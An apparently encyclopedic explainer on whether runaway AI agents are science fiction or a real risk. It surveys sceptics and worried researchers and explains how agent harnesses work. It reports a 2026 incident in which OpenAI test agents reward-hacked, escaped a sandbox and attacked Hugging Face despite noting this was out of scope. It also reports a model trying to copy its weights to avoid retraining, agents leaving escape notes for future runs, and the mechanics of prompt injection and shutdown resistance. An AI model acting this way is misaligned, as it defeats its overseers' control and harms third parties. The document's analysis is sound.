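# Runaway AI: science fiction, or a foreseeable risk of deploying language-model agents?

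## What does "runaway AI" mean?

Runaway AI is a loose name for an artificial intelligence system that acts beyond what people have authorised and that they cannot easily stop. The phrase is older than the systems people now apply it to. *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), an article on the website Hot Air, used it for a machine that pursues its own goals "to the obvious exclusion of every human consideration", and gave a chess-playing robot as its example. The present dispute is about language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which companies and private users connect to inboxes, web browsers and other software and leave to work alone. Some people regard a runaway as science fiction. Others expect one sooner or later, but disagree on whether to blame the people who deploy these systems or the models' behaviour.

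### Models, agents and sandboxes

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. It does nothing between calls. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which for practical purposes are the model, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Some companies keep their weights private, while others release "open-weight" models that anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, puts open-weight models three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. It also warns that nobody can take back a release and that users can remove the safety features fairly easily.

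An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a goal and tools. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes the model's output to a browser or command line, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. To set up an agent, a person needs only a model, some tools such as web search, and a set of instructions (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

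Agents vary a good deal in how much they do alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale of autonomy that runs from "tool" through "consultant", "collaborator" and "expert" to "agent". A human using a "tool" controls the whole task and hands over only routine parts, while an "agent" is fully autonomous. Most products that people call agents sit below that top level.

Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems and the internet. Safeguards are a separate layer, made up of the model's trained refusals, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitors that report them. Testers often switch safeguards off to measure the full extent of what a model can do, which leaves only the sandbox to contain the agent.

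### Rogue agents and self-sovereign agents

The word "runaway" covers three different steps. In the first, an agent exceeds its authorisation, meaning that it does something its owner had not allowed. The act can be petty. Tuquero reports that in August 2026 a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class. It booked him into classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and removed a stranger from a waiting list to move him up. It is at least doubtful that he had allowed this. Agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, clearly exceeded their authorisation in July 2026, when they got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions did not explicitly set out. Taken literally, that is too broad,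 because people use agents so that they don't have to spell out every action.

The second step is to run on computers that the owner does not control. If the model copies its own weights there, researchers call it self-exfiltration. A human thief could also copy them there, and the weights of an open-weight model are already public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This can fall short of the second step, because it could happen inside the developer's own data centre. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially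 within months.

An agent takes the third step when it sustains itself and spreads. Large models are expensive to run, so an agent without an owner would need an income. It would also need somewhere to run and probably several copies of itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for an agent that sustains itself in this way without a human sponsor. The paper notes that today's agents typically depend on computing power and services that a human operator provides.

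Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, used the July incident to distinguish rogue agents from self-sovereign ones. A rogue agent acts outside its authorisation, wherever it runs. A self-sovereign agent pays its own running costs, and its weights are not kept in any single place where a human could shut it down. The July agents were rogue but not sovereign, since their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines and the agents made no attempt to copy them or find other computers. An agent that supported itself through honest freelance work and answered to nobody would be sovereign but not rogue, and Ball opposes banning such agents because he thinks a ban would push them towards crime. He expects some agents to be both, and calls the arrival of sovereign ones inevitable. The July incident is good evidence that agents can go rogue, but his claim about sovereign agents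 rests on a forecast that the necessary abilities are either ones customers will pay for or by-products of making models more capable.

Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead, and they define it more strictly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The July incident would hardly qualify, because OpenAI could still have cut the power. Runaway self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system that then designs an even better one, is a separate idea. An agent could spread without becoming more capable, and a system could improve rapidly without leaving its owner's computers.

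### Three ways it could start

A person might release an agent on purpose. Ball writes that he has met people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as a sort of performance art or because they are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe.

A more ordinary cause is that someone carelessly gives an agent a broad instruction and wide access, then does not watch what it does. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that developers train these models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect of the models, such as not hacking into systems.

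An agent may also do something nobody asked for. Sap's colleague Vincent Conitzer told Tuquero that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes set them impossible tasks, and that some of those agents then looked for ways to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Gruetzemacher adds that many agents may interact faster than people can supervise them, causing trouble through their combined behavior rather than through any one agent.

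Real cases can involve both careless testing and misbehaviour by the models. In the July incident, OpenAI's staff had reduced the safeguards and built the sandbox that failed, but the agents found the way out and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do.

### From *Erewhon* to the chess robot

The worry began in fiction. Gruetzemacher traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although the machines in it never take control. Alan Turing cited the book the one time he mentioned the danger. Later stories featured the scientist whose artificial creature turns on its maker, and Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, to which people online compared the July agents. The technical argument doesn't require machines to become conscious or to hate us, as they usually do in fiction.

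In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". He defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A robot with the harmless goal of playing good chess would therefore have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues by the same reasoning that the robot should get more resources if they would mean better chess, make copies of itself if they would play more chess, and resist a change of goal if it would mean less chess. Philosophers call such aims instrumental, because they are means to almost any final goal.

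A little arithmetic shows that the assumptions are easy to meet. Suppose the robot will win *n* more games if it stays on, the chance that somebody switches it off before it plays any of them is *p*, and blocking the switch takes the time it would need to win *c* games. The robot can expect (1 − *p*)*n* wins if it leaves the switch alone and *n* − *c* if it blocks it. Blocking the switch wins more games whenever *pn* is greater than *c*, which is nearly always true for a robot with thousands of games left to play. Russell made the same point in Scientific American with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee.

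In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) gives a reason to think that a real machine would calculate like this. He appeals to a theorem in economics that a system can be led into losses if it does not act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and so would move towards being a consistent maximiser, to which the arithmetic applies.

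That last step is the weakest part of the argument. An ordinary chess program has a goal in some sense, but it searches only positions on a board, and none of those positions represents somebody unplugging it. *AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. He concluded that people need to design the goals of autonomous systems with care, not that they should stop building them.

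### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected instead that Omohundro had built goals and action into the definition of "artificial intelligence". Karnofsky then helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why he would not recommend one that worked on the dangers of AI. He distinguished agents from tools such as Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. Both tools and agents calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a human, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, so he expected even very advanced AI to come as a tool by default. He favoured security measures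 to stop people in a race for power from launching an agent anyway.

A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was not reassured. He said he first writes something that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He called this move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression".

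*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) turned that observation into a general argument about economics and intelligence. If a human accounts for some share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person to approve decisions can never become more than twice as fast, however good the software gets, so a competitor will remove the person. Agents also have an advantage in intelligence, because a system that can choose which data to look at, when to search and how long to compute will learn more than one that passively receives its inputs. An agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one.

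Karnofsky and Gwern were each partly right. A language model is in effect Karnofsky's tool, because it produces text and separate software carries out the action. But people wrote that software almost at once, for roughly the reasons Gwern gave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the deployment and autonomy of agents rose sharply during 2025. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that building agents makes business sense because users want them. They also argue that training models to be effective itself makes them more driven, so leaving out the second instruction would not be enough. Gwern's economic argument cannot settle that claim, which is about the models rather than the market.

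### Bengio on rogue AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that language models had "little or no agency" by themselves but that people could transform them into systems that pursue goals. Language models were by then in wide use, and hobbyists had already built Auto-GPT, an early program that turned one into an agent.

He argues that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. A computer with human-level learning would then surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far faster than any human. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system with goals of its own. Unless those goals strictly included human well-being, the system would be "potentially rogue", meaning that it could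 do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He concludes that such a system could exist, not that it will. Designers might learn to give machines the right goals, but he replies that they have not managed it yet, and that a small error matters more as the gap in power between machines and people widens.

In Bengio's simplest scenario, a person who wants mass death knows how to build a runaway AI and does so. He also points to unintended subgoals, much as Omohundro does, and to competition, which rewards whoever builds the more autonomous system. He suggested banning autonomy and agency for systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but agents more capable than GPT-4 are now everyday products.

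Bengio's threshold for calling an AI rogue is far higher than Ball's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face met Ball's definition but came nowhere near Bengio's, and they didn't need superintelligence to break in. The evidence from 2026 therefore concerns a more modest fear than Bengio's, and one that is harder to dismiss.

The first question is whether runaway AI can happen. The first step can already happen, but it is still unclear whether an agent could leave its owner's computers and keep running without an owner. The second question is whose doing it would be. The July incident offers evidence for both sides, since the safeguards had been lowered but nobody had asked for the attack.

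## Why do some people call it science fiction?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about what their work has led to. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the year's incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

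Most sceptics, including LeCun, accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they reject the idea that a machine wanted something and escaped. Some of their arguments are about what language models are, and others are about who spreads the story and what they gain from it.

### No desires, only text

A language model predicts text, which doesn't require it to want anything, let alone want to stay alive. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, argue that the models behind the July break-in had no intentions, so it is misleading to say they disobeyed anyone. The six academics class the break-in as reward hacking, which even a Roomba robot vacuum can do, and add that a slightly more capable Roomba could still hardly destroy humanity.

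*Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), by Eryk Salvaggio in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, explains how a text predictor could attack a company without wanting to. After basic training on text, engineers give a model problems whose answers they can check, and reward the wording that tends to lead to correct ones. A word such as "perhaps" leads to more text than "nope" does, and the longer the model writes, the likelier it is to reach an answer that earns the reward. OpenAI then gave its models 898 hacking puzzles, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and no way to quit. Salvaggio reports that 93% of the puzzles the agents discussed with one another came from the unsolved group. The trouble started with a note that "perhaps" the answer was online, and the model continued from there.

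Salvaggio also objects to talk of 1,200 agents, because in practice this was one model run 1,200 times, with 1,200 chances to make the same mistake. The correction is good but not very reassuring. If a model tries to get out of its sandbox in one run out of a thousand, the chance that it tries at least once in 1,200 independent runs is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The July runs weren't independent, since the agents read one another's notes and one lapse could spread.

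None of this makes an agent safe. A chess program has no wish to win, but its opponent should still expect it to find the winning move. Similarly, a goal in a prompt and training that rewards persistence can keep an agent trying one route after another. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball makes the same argument about survival for agents with long tasks that Omohundro made for the chess robot. The Roomba comparison leaves out what a system can reach. A vacuum cleaner that games its reward is a nuisance in one living room, but the same fault led a skilled hacking program into another company's servers.

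LeCun's remark that the agents did what they had been asked is true only in a narrow sense. OpenAI had asked for a high score, but nobody had asked the agents to get it the way they did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. A company might prefer that description to "badly supervised", but other evidence supports it. One agent's output, which METR published and Salvaggio reproduces, described an attack on external infrastructure as "outside intended scope". Whether or not the agent understood that text, it had stated the limit correctly, and it went ahead anyway, giving as its reasons that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it.

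The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that agents will try to preserve themselves. The July agents were after test answers and took no steps to survive a shutdown. Laboratory tests offer some evidence the other way. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes a test in which that company's Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its own weights after testers led it to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it. So a model can behave as if it were protecting itself when the situation suggests it, but the test doesn't show how often one would do so in ordinary use. Dubach similarly argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the July incident, one unusual evaluation with reduced safeguards, tells us little about how often agents will do such things.

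### Inert between calls

Another objection is that a language model, like a pocket calculator, does nothing until someone runs it, and so cannot run away. Archer, a Bluesky user quoted in Platformer, wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action".

A language model runs only when something calls it, but an agent's harness keeps calling it, and no person needs to be present. It is harder to say whether anything carries over from one run to the next, since an agent's work does not change the model's weights.

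In July, the agents used the names of files and folders in shared storage to leave notes for other agents and for later runs. Platformer also cites a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently meant for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters based its report on three people familiar with the matter and could not establish a link between those notes and the July attack.

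Salvaggio finds the note-passing unsurprising because a model can hold only so much text at once and needs notes to finish long jobs, and because OpenAI had trained its models in ways that encouraged collaboration. This explanation is probably right, and it's also why inertness offers so little protection. A later run can read the notes and continue a plan that an earlier run began, just as a nurse can read the handover sheet and continue a treatment that someone else began. The only part of the objection that remains is that, at least for now, an agent depends on a harness and a computer that somebody has to keep running.

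### Imitating the robot stories

Perhaps the agents were only acting out stories from their training data. Another Bluesky user told Platformer that the model behind the attack "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Humans have written many stories about machines that become conscious and rebel, so a program that continues human writing will sometimes continue those stories.

The best case for calling runaway AI science fiction came from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion, and Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype* (Muldowney, Hanna and Bender, 2026) points out that an agent could post only after a person had given it access to the site. Models on a forum for AI agents are also likely to write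 stories about AI, and models tend to produce the same stories. Salvaggio mentions that people who ask for a creative short story often get one about a man named Elias in a lighthouse. If a hundred agents all write about freedom, they may be repeating one model's writing habit.

Platformer replies that the source of the idea matters little to the victim. An actor playing a burglar steals nothing because the jewels are props, but an agent with a working command line acts on real systems. Hugging Face had to clean up the same servers whether or not the attacker was copying a story. If stories about rogue machines make rogue behaviour more likely, that is another reason to worry.

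Imitation also poorly explains what happened in July. Stories about robot uprisings seldom involve stealing the answers to a test, but one would expect it from a system that developers had rewarded for correct answers. Imitation better explains how agents write about themselves. Dubach treats such self-reports as leads to investigate, not as evidence in their own right, which seems the right rule for both reassuring and alarming statements.

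### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more serious position, because it doesn't depend on belittling the systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, which allows for very large effects. They oppose treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They see it as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they think this doesn't require drastic policies.

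According to 4o4-ai's summary of their later guide to the thesis, they argue partly that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so individuals, organisations and governments have many chances to step in. They also reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to machines far beyond human ability. The essay, in a passage quoted in a Jotwell review, compares the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it made sense to prepare for an industrial world but trying to predict electricity would have been futile.

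The record of past forecasts gives some support to people who call runaway AI science fiction. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised, while the harm that some people suffer from AI companions surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its abilities. Everyone should therefore be humble about their predictions, including those who predict that AI will stay under control.

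The July attack only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. Security researchers whose views appear in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, judged the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable, which is how a normal technology ought to fail. But the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. It did its damage during testing, before deployment, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise. Dubach suggests that an evaluation that can reach another company's live systems is already a deployment. If Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that, their thesis would still hold, but deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, where customers and most regulators cannot intervene.

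Hattiangadi and colleagues put the probability of an AI apocalypse at close to zero. They argue that nobody has a precise plan for building artificial general intelligence, and that progress could stall on hardware, data, model design or a missing discovery in cognitive science. They also see no reason to expect machines to build something more intelligent than themselves when people don't know how to.

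The bottlenecks are real possibilities, but they support a weaker conclusion than the six academics draw. They call the prospect of such machines "highly uncertain" and then conclude that the danger must be tiny, but deep uncertainty is a reason to avoid confident numbers, whether high or low. A builder also doesn't need to understand a skill to build something that has it. For example, programmers have lost to chess programs they wrote themselves. In any case, the argument concerns superintelligence, which the July agents did not need to act as they did.

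### Hype and publicity

Other critics argue that stories of runaway AI benefit the companies that build it. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that tales of escaping agents win press coverage and impress potential investors. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI escape blame for neglecting basic engineering while presenting its models as extremely powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, likewise complains that describing AI in human terms shields the company from criticism for serious technical blunders and even earns it admiration.

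The critics disagree about whether the supposed advertising works. LeCun told Forlini that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the doom story on everybody else, but that its leaders now seem to believe their own myth. If so, they are mistaken rather than dishonest, and showing that they are mistaken requires examining their claims.

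Dean Ball expected many readers to make the same accusation and dismiss his essay as "science-fiction hype" from American companies that wanted to shut down open-weight AI and raise their valuations before going public. He answered that a ban on open-weight models would not stop self-sovereign agents, and he saw a plausible case for having more open-weight models as a defence. These views suggest that he wasn't lobbying for a ban, but they don't show that his forecast is right.

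Some people suspected that the July incident was a stunt. In the title of a commentary that the programmer Simon Willison linked to on his blog (Willison, 2026), Martin Alderson asked whether this was the first known runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The order of events makes a stunt hard to believe. Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent, but it learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then called the attack a crime, according to *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). By then he had an interest of his own, because he wanted OpenAI to contribute $100 million worth of computing power, but he had no interest in accusing OpenAI when his company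 first reported an unknown intruder.

There is also evidence from a government body with nothing to sell, Britain's AI Security Institute. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. OpenAI's wish to look powerful may well have shaped how it described events, but it can't explain Hugging Face's records or the institute's.

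### The distraction argument

Runaway AI could be a real danger and still get too much attention. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. He was responding to coverage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hattiangadi and colleagues see AI's effect on the climate as the neglected danger. They cite a projection that AI will use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, and they expect fossil fuels to meet most of the extra demand.

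Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, makes a political version of the complaint. She says the doomers tell a story in which technology has all the agency and humans have none. She also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor calling AI normal, because this suggests that AI is simply the next step of progress and that people have no choice but to accept it, when she thinks they do.

Many on the left dismiss warnings about runaway AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips (2026) replies in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, that the hype and the danger can both be real. Futrelle (2026) calls for fear and aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation.

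Phillips has the stronger logical argument. Climate change may well be the greater threat, but that doesn't affect whether an agent can get out of its sandbox. The distraction argument has some force as a claim about priorities, because a television interview about extinction leaves little time to discuss who designed the sandbox. But the choice between priorities is less stark for rogue agents than for extinction, because the basic engineering practice Khlaaf demands would serve people worried about present harms and people worried about runaways equally well.

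### Did July change anyone's mind?

Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes two opposite readings of the July incident. In one, hundreds of agents found each other and developed a primitive culture that they passed on to successors. In the other, it was an ordinary security failure involving a poor sandbox, exposed passwords and excessive privileges. The records, which include more than 70,000 messages and files, fall between the two.

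The most popular version of the first reading came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of three consecutive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacked this language, with support from the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. Yet Seth accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must massively improve their tests and sandboxes. Similarly, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism but reported that more and more researchers wanted AI development to slow down.

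LeCun and Watters did not change their positions, and Marcus still rejects predictions of imminent extinction, although he credits Coxon with showing what people inside the companies think. Salvaggio has conceded more than most. Critics of language models have long called them "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat patterns from their training text without understanding. Salvaggio still uses the comparison, but he now says that the newest systems are no longer limited to patterns from that text and that agents do succeed at tasks. He writes that what they are doing is "still worth worrying about".

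Dean Ball has become more willing to talk about self-sovereign agents, which he had long expected. He admits that he and many colleagues in AI policy kept their public remarks vague, especially in 2024 and 2025, when mentioning any serious risk got people labelled "doomers", and he has since apologised for it. If his account is accurate, people in the field sounded more sceptical in public during those years than they were.

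## How is a language model turned into an agent?

A language model only produces text, as the sceptics rightly say. The harness turns that text into actions, and its core is short enough to write out in full.

### The loop

Developers train models to write requests in a fixed format when a task calls for something other than words. Such a request, known as a tool call, names a tool and says what to use it on. For the model it is just more text. The harness looks for tool calls in the model's output and carries them out, roughly like this:

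```
text = instructions + list of tools + goal
repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(text)
    text = text + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    if the user's settings allow the tool call:
        result = run the tool call
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    text = text + result
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the local library closes on Saturday and save the answer in a file. On the first turn, the model receives its instructions, the list of tools (a web browser and a file editor) and the request. It continues this text with a tool call to open the library's website. The harness opens the page and adds the opening hours to the end of the text. On the second turn, the model receives everything so far and writes a call to save "Saturday: 4 pm" in a file. The harness saves the file and adds a line confirming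 it. On the third turn, the text contains the request, the hours and the confirmation, so the model tells the user that the job is done. The loop ends because this output contains no tool call.

If the website had been down, the error message would have gone into the text instead, and the model would probably have tried a search engine. Nobody has to program that persistence separately. The 50-turn limit and the permission check, however, are part of the harness, so whoever writes or configures it decides how long the agent may run and what it may do.

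The last line of the program is also a weakness, because it adds whatever a tool returns to the same text as the user's request. A sentence on the library's website telling readers to delete their files would reach the model in much the same way as an instruction from its owner. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of working agents, describes it as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. Developers can train models to ignore such sentences, which often works, but the harness can't guarantee that a model will ignore them.

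### Memory, timers, credentials and helpers

The library agent retains nothing when its loop ends. OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular in early 2026, adds several features that let an agent persist longer and access more systems.

An agent can also have memory on disk. OpenClaw, for example, keeps long-term notes, a daily log, and files that describe the agent's role, personality and operating instructions. The harness adds the instruction files to the model's input on every turn. When the input gets too long, the harness prompts the model to save anything important before compressing the rest. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so its behaviour can change from week to week while its weights stay the same. Anyone who gets text into the files can also influence every later run.

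OpenClaw also has a timer. Every 30 minutes by default, it prompts the model to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the harness hides the reply. Owners can also schedule jobs, such as a briefing at seven each morning. Both the checks and the scheduled jobs start without a human message. But Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely scheduled work unless the owner told them to, and kept asking for detailed instructions even when they were supposed to act alone.

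Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, let an agent act in their owner's name. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default access all the files, credentials and services on the machine. An agent with access to the owner's email account can send a bad sentence to the owner's boss, whereas a chatbot can only show it to the user.

With money, an agent can do more than use its owner's accounts. Axios' *The bot population bomb* mentions Rentahuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people to do physical jobs. An agent can also pay for its own computing, as agents in a harness called Automaton do.

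Finally, an agent can start other agents. It does this with an ordinary tool call, which makes the harness run the same loop with a new goal. At the start of 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge presented Gas Town, a system that organises dozens of coding agents and, according to Axios, has them monitor one another. The owner of such a system mostly reads what agents report about other agents. The number of agents can also grow quickly: if each one starts two more, ten generations add up to 1,023 agents, unless someone has set a limit.

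### Does the model's maker have to agree?

A closed model runs on computers that its maker or the maker's partners control. The harness sends the text over the internet and receives the continuation, so the company can keep records, refuse a request or close the account. With an open-weight model, the third line of the program can call a copy on the user's own machine, which the maker can't monitor or switch off. The loop, the memory files and the timer are ordinary software that anyone can write or download. A licence may forbid some uses, but the maker can't enforce it without finding out about them.

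The best open-weight models are far too large for a laptop, so many people pay a company to run them, and that company still has some control over their use. One agent in *Agents of Chaos*, Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through Moonshot's own service. When researchers asked Quinn about the 20-year sentence for the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, or about research into censorship by language models, the replies broke off with "unknown error". A user in that position can switch to another company that runs the same model, or buy the hardware, and Moonshot then has no control over how the model is run.

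### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and the program prompted GPT-4 to write a plan, criticise it and choose a command. Auto-GPT normally waited for the user to approve each command, but its "continuous mode" ran commands without approval. Within weeks somebody had used Auto-GPT to make ChaosGPT, an agent given the goal of destroying humanity.

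Auto-GPT rarely finished anything substantial. It ran the same web search over and over, or kept dividing a job into smaller jobs without doing any of them. GPT-4 could take in only a few thousand words at once, so earlier steps no longer fit in its input. When one step went wrong, the next step built on the mistake.

An agent works in a loop, so even a small chance of error at each step can make it likely to fail a long task. If it gets each step right with probability *r* and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps is *r*^*n*. That chance falls below one half at the 14th step if *r* is 95%, but not until the 139th if *r* is 99.5%. Real agents notice and repair some mistakes, so the formula underestimates their chance of success in both cases, but it still explains how much the same simple loop could gain from a better model.

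OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then briefly Moltbot, could use much better models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The owner sets up the agent by talking to it, choosing its name and personality, and then sends it messages through an ordinary chat service.

The set-up was easier than Auto-GPT's, but Shapira and colleagues describe it as messy and prone to failure. They installed missing software by hand, and the agents needed a lot of help to get email accounts. When talking to an agent didn't solve a problem, the researchers brought in a separate coding agent, which usually did better. Even getting an agent to "check your email and respond when appropriate" took days. At first the agent kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop.

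### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

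*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the "50% time horizon". It measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

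GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

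*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November because METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That fits the earlier figure, since two doublings in about seven months would turn 12 hours into 48.

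METR's time horizons are less certain than the trend in them, because the human times in its new task set are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, an error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

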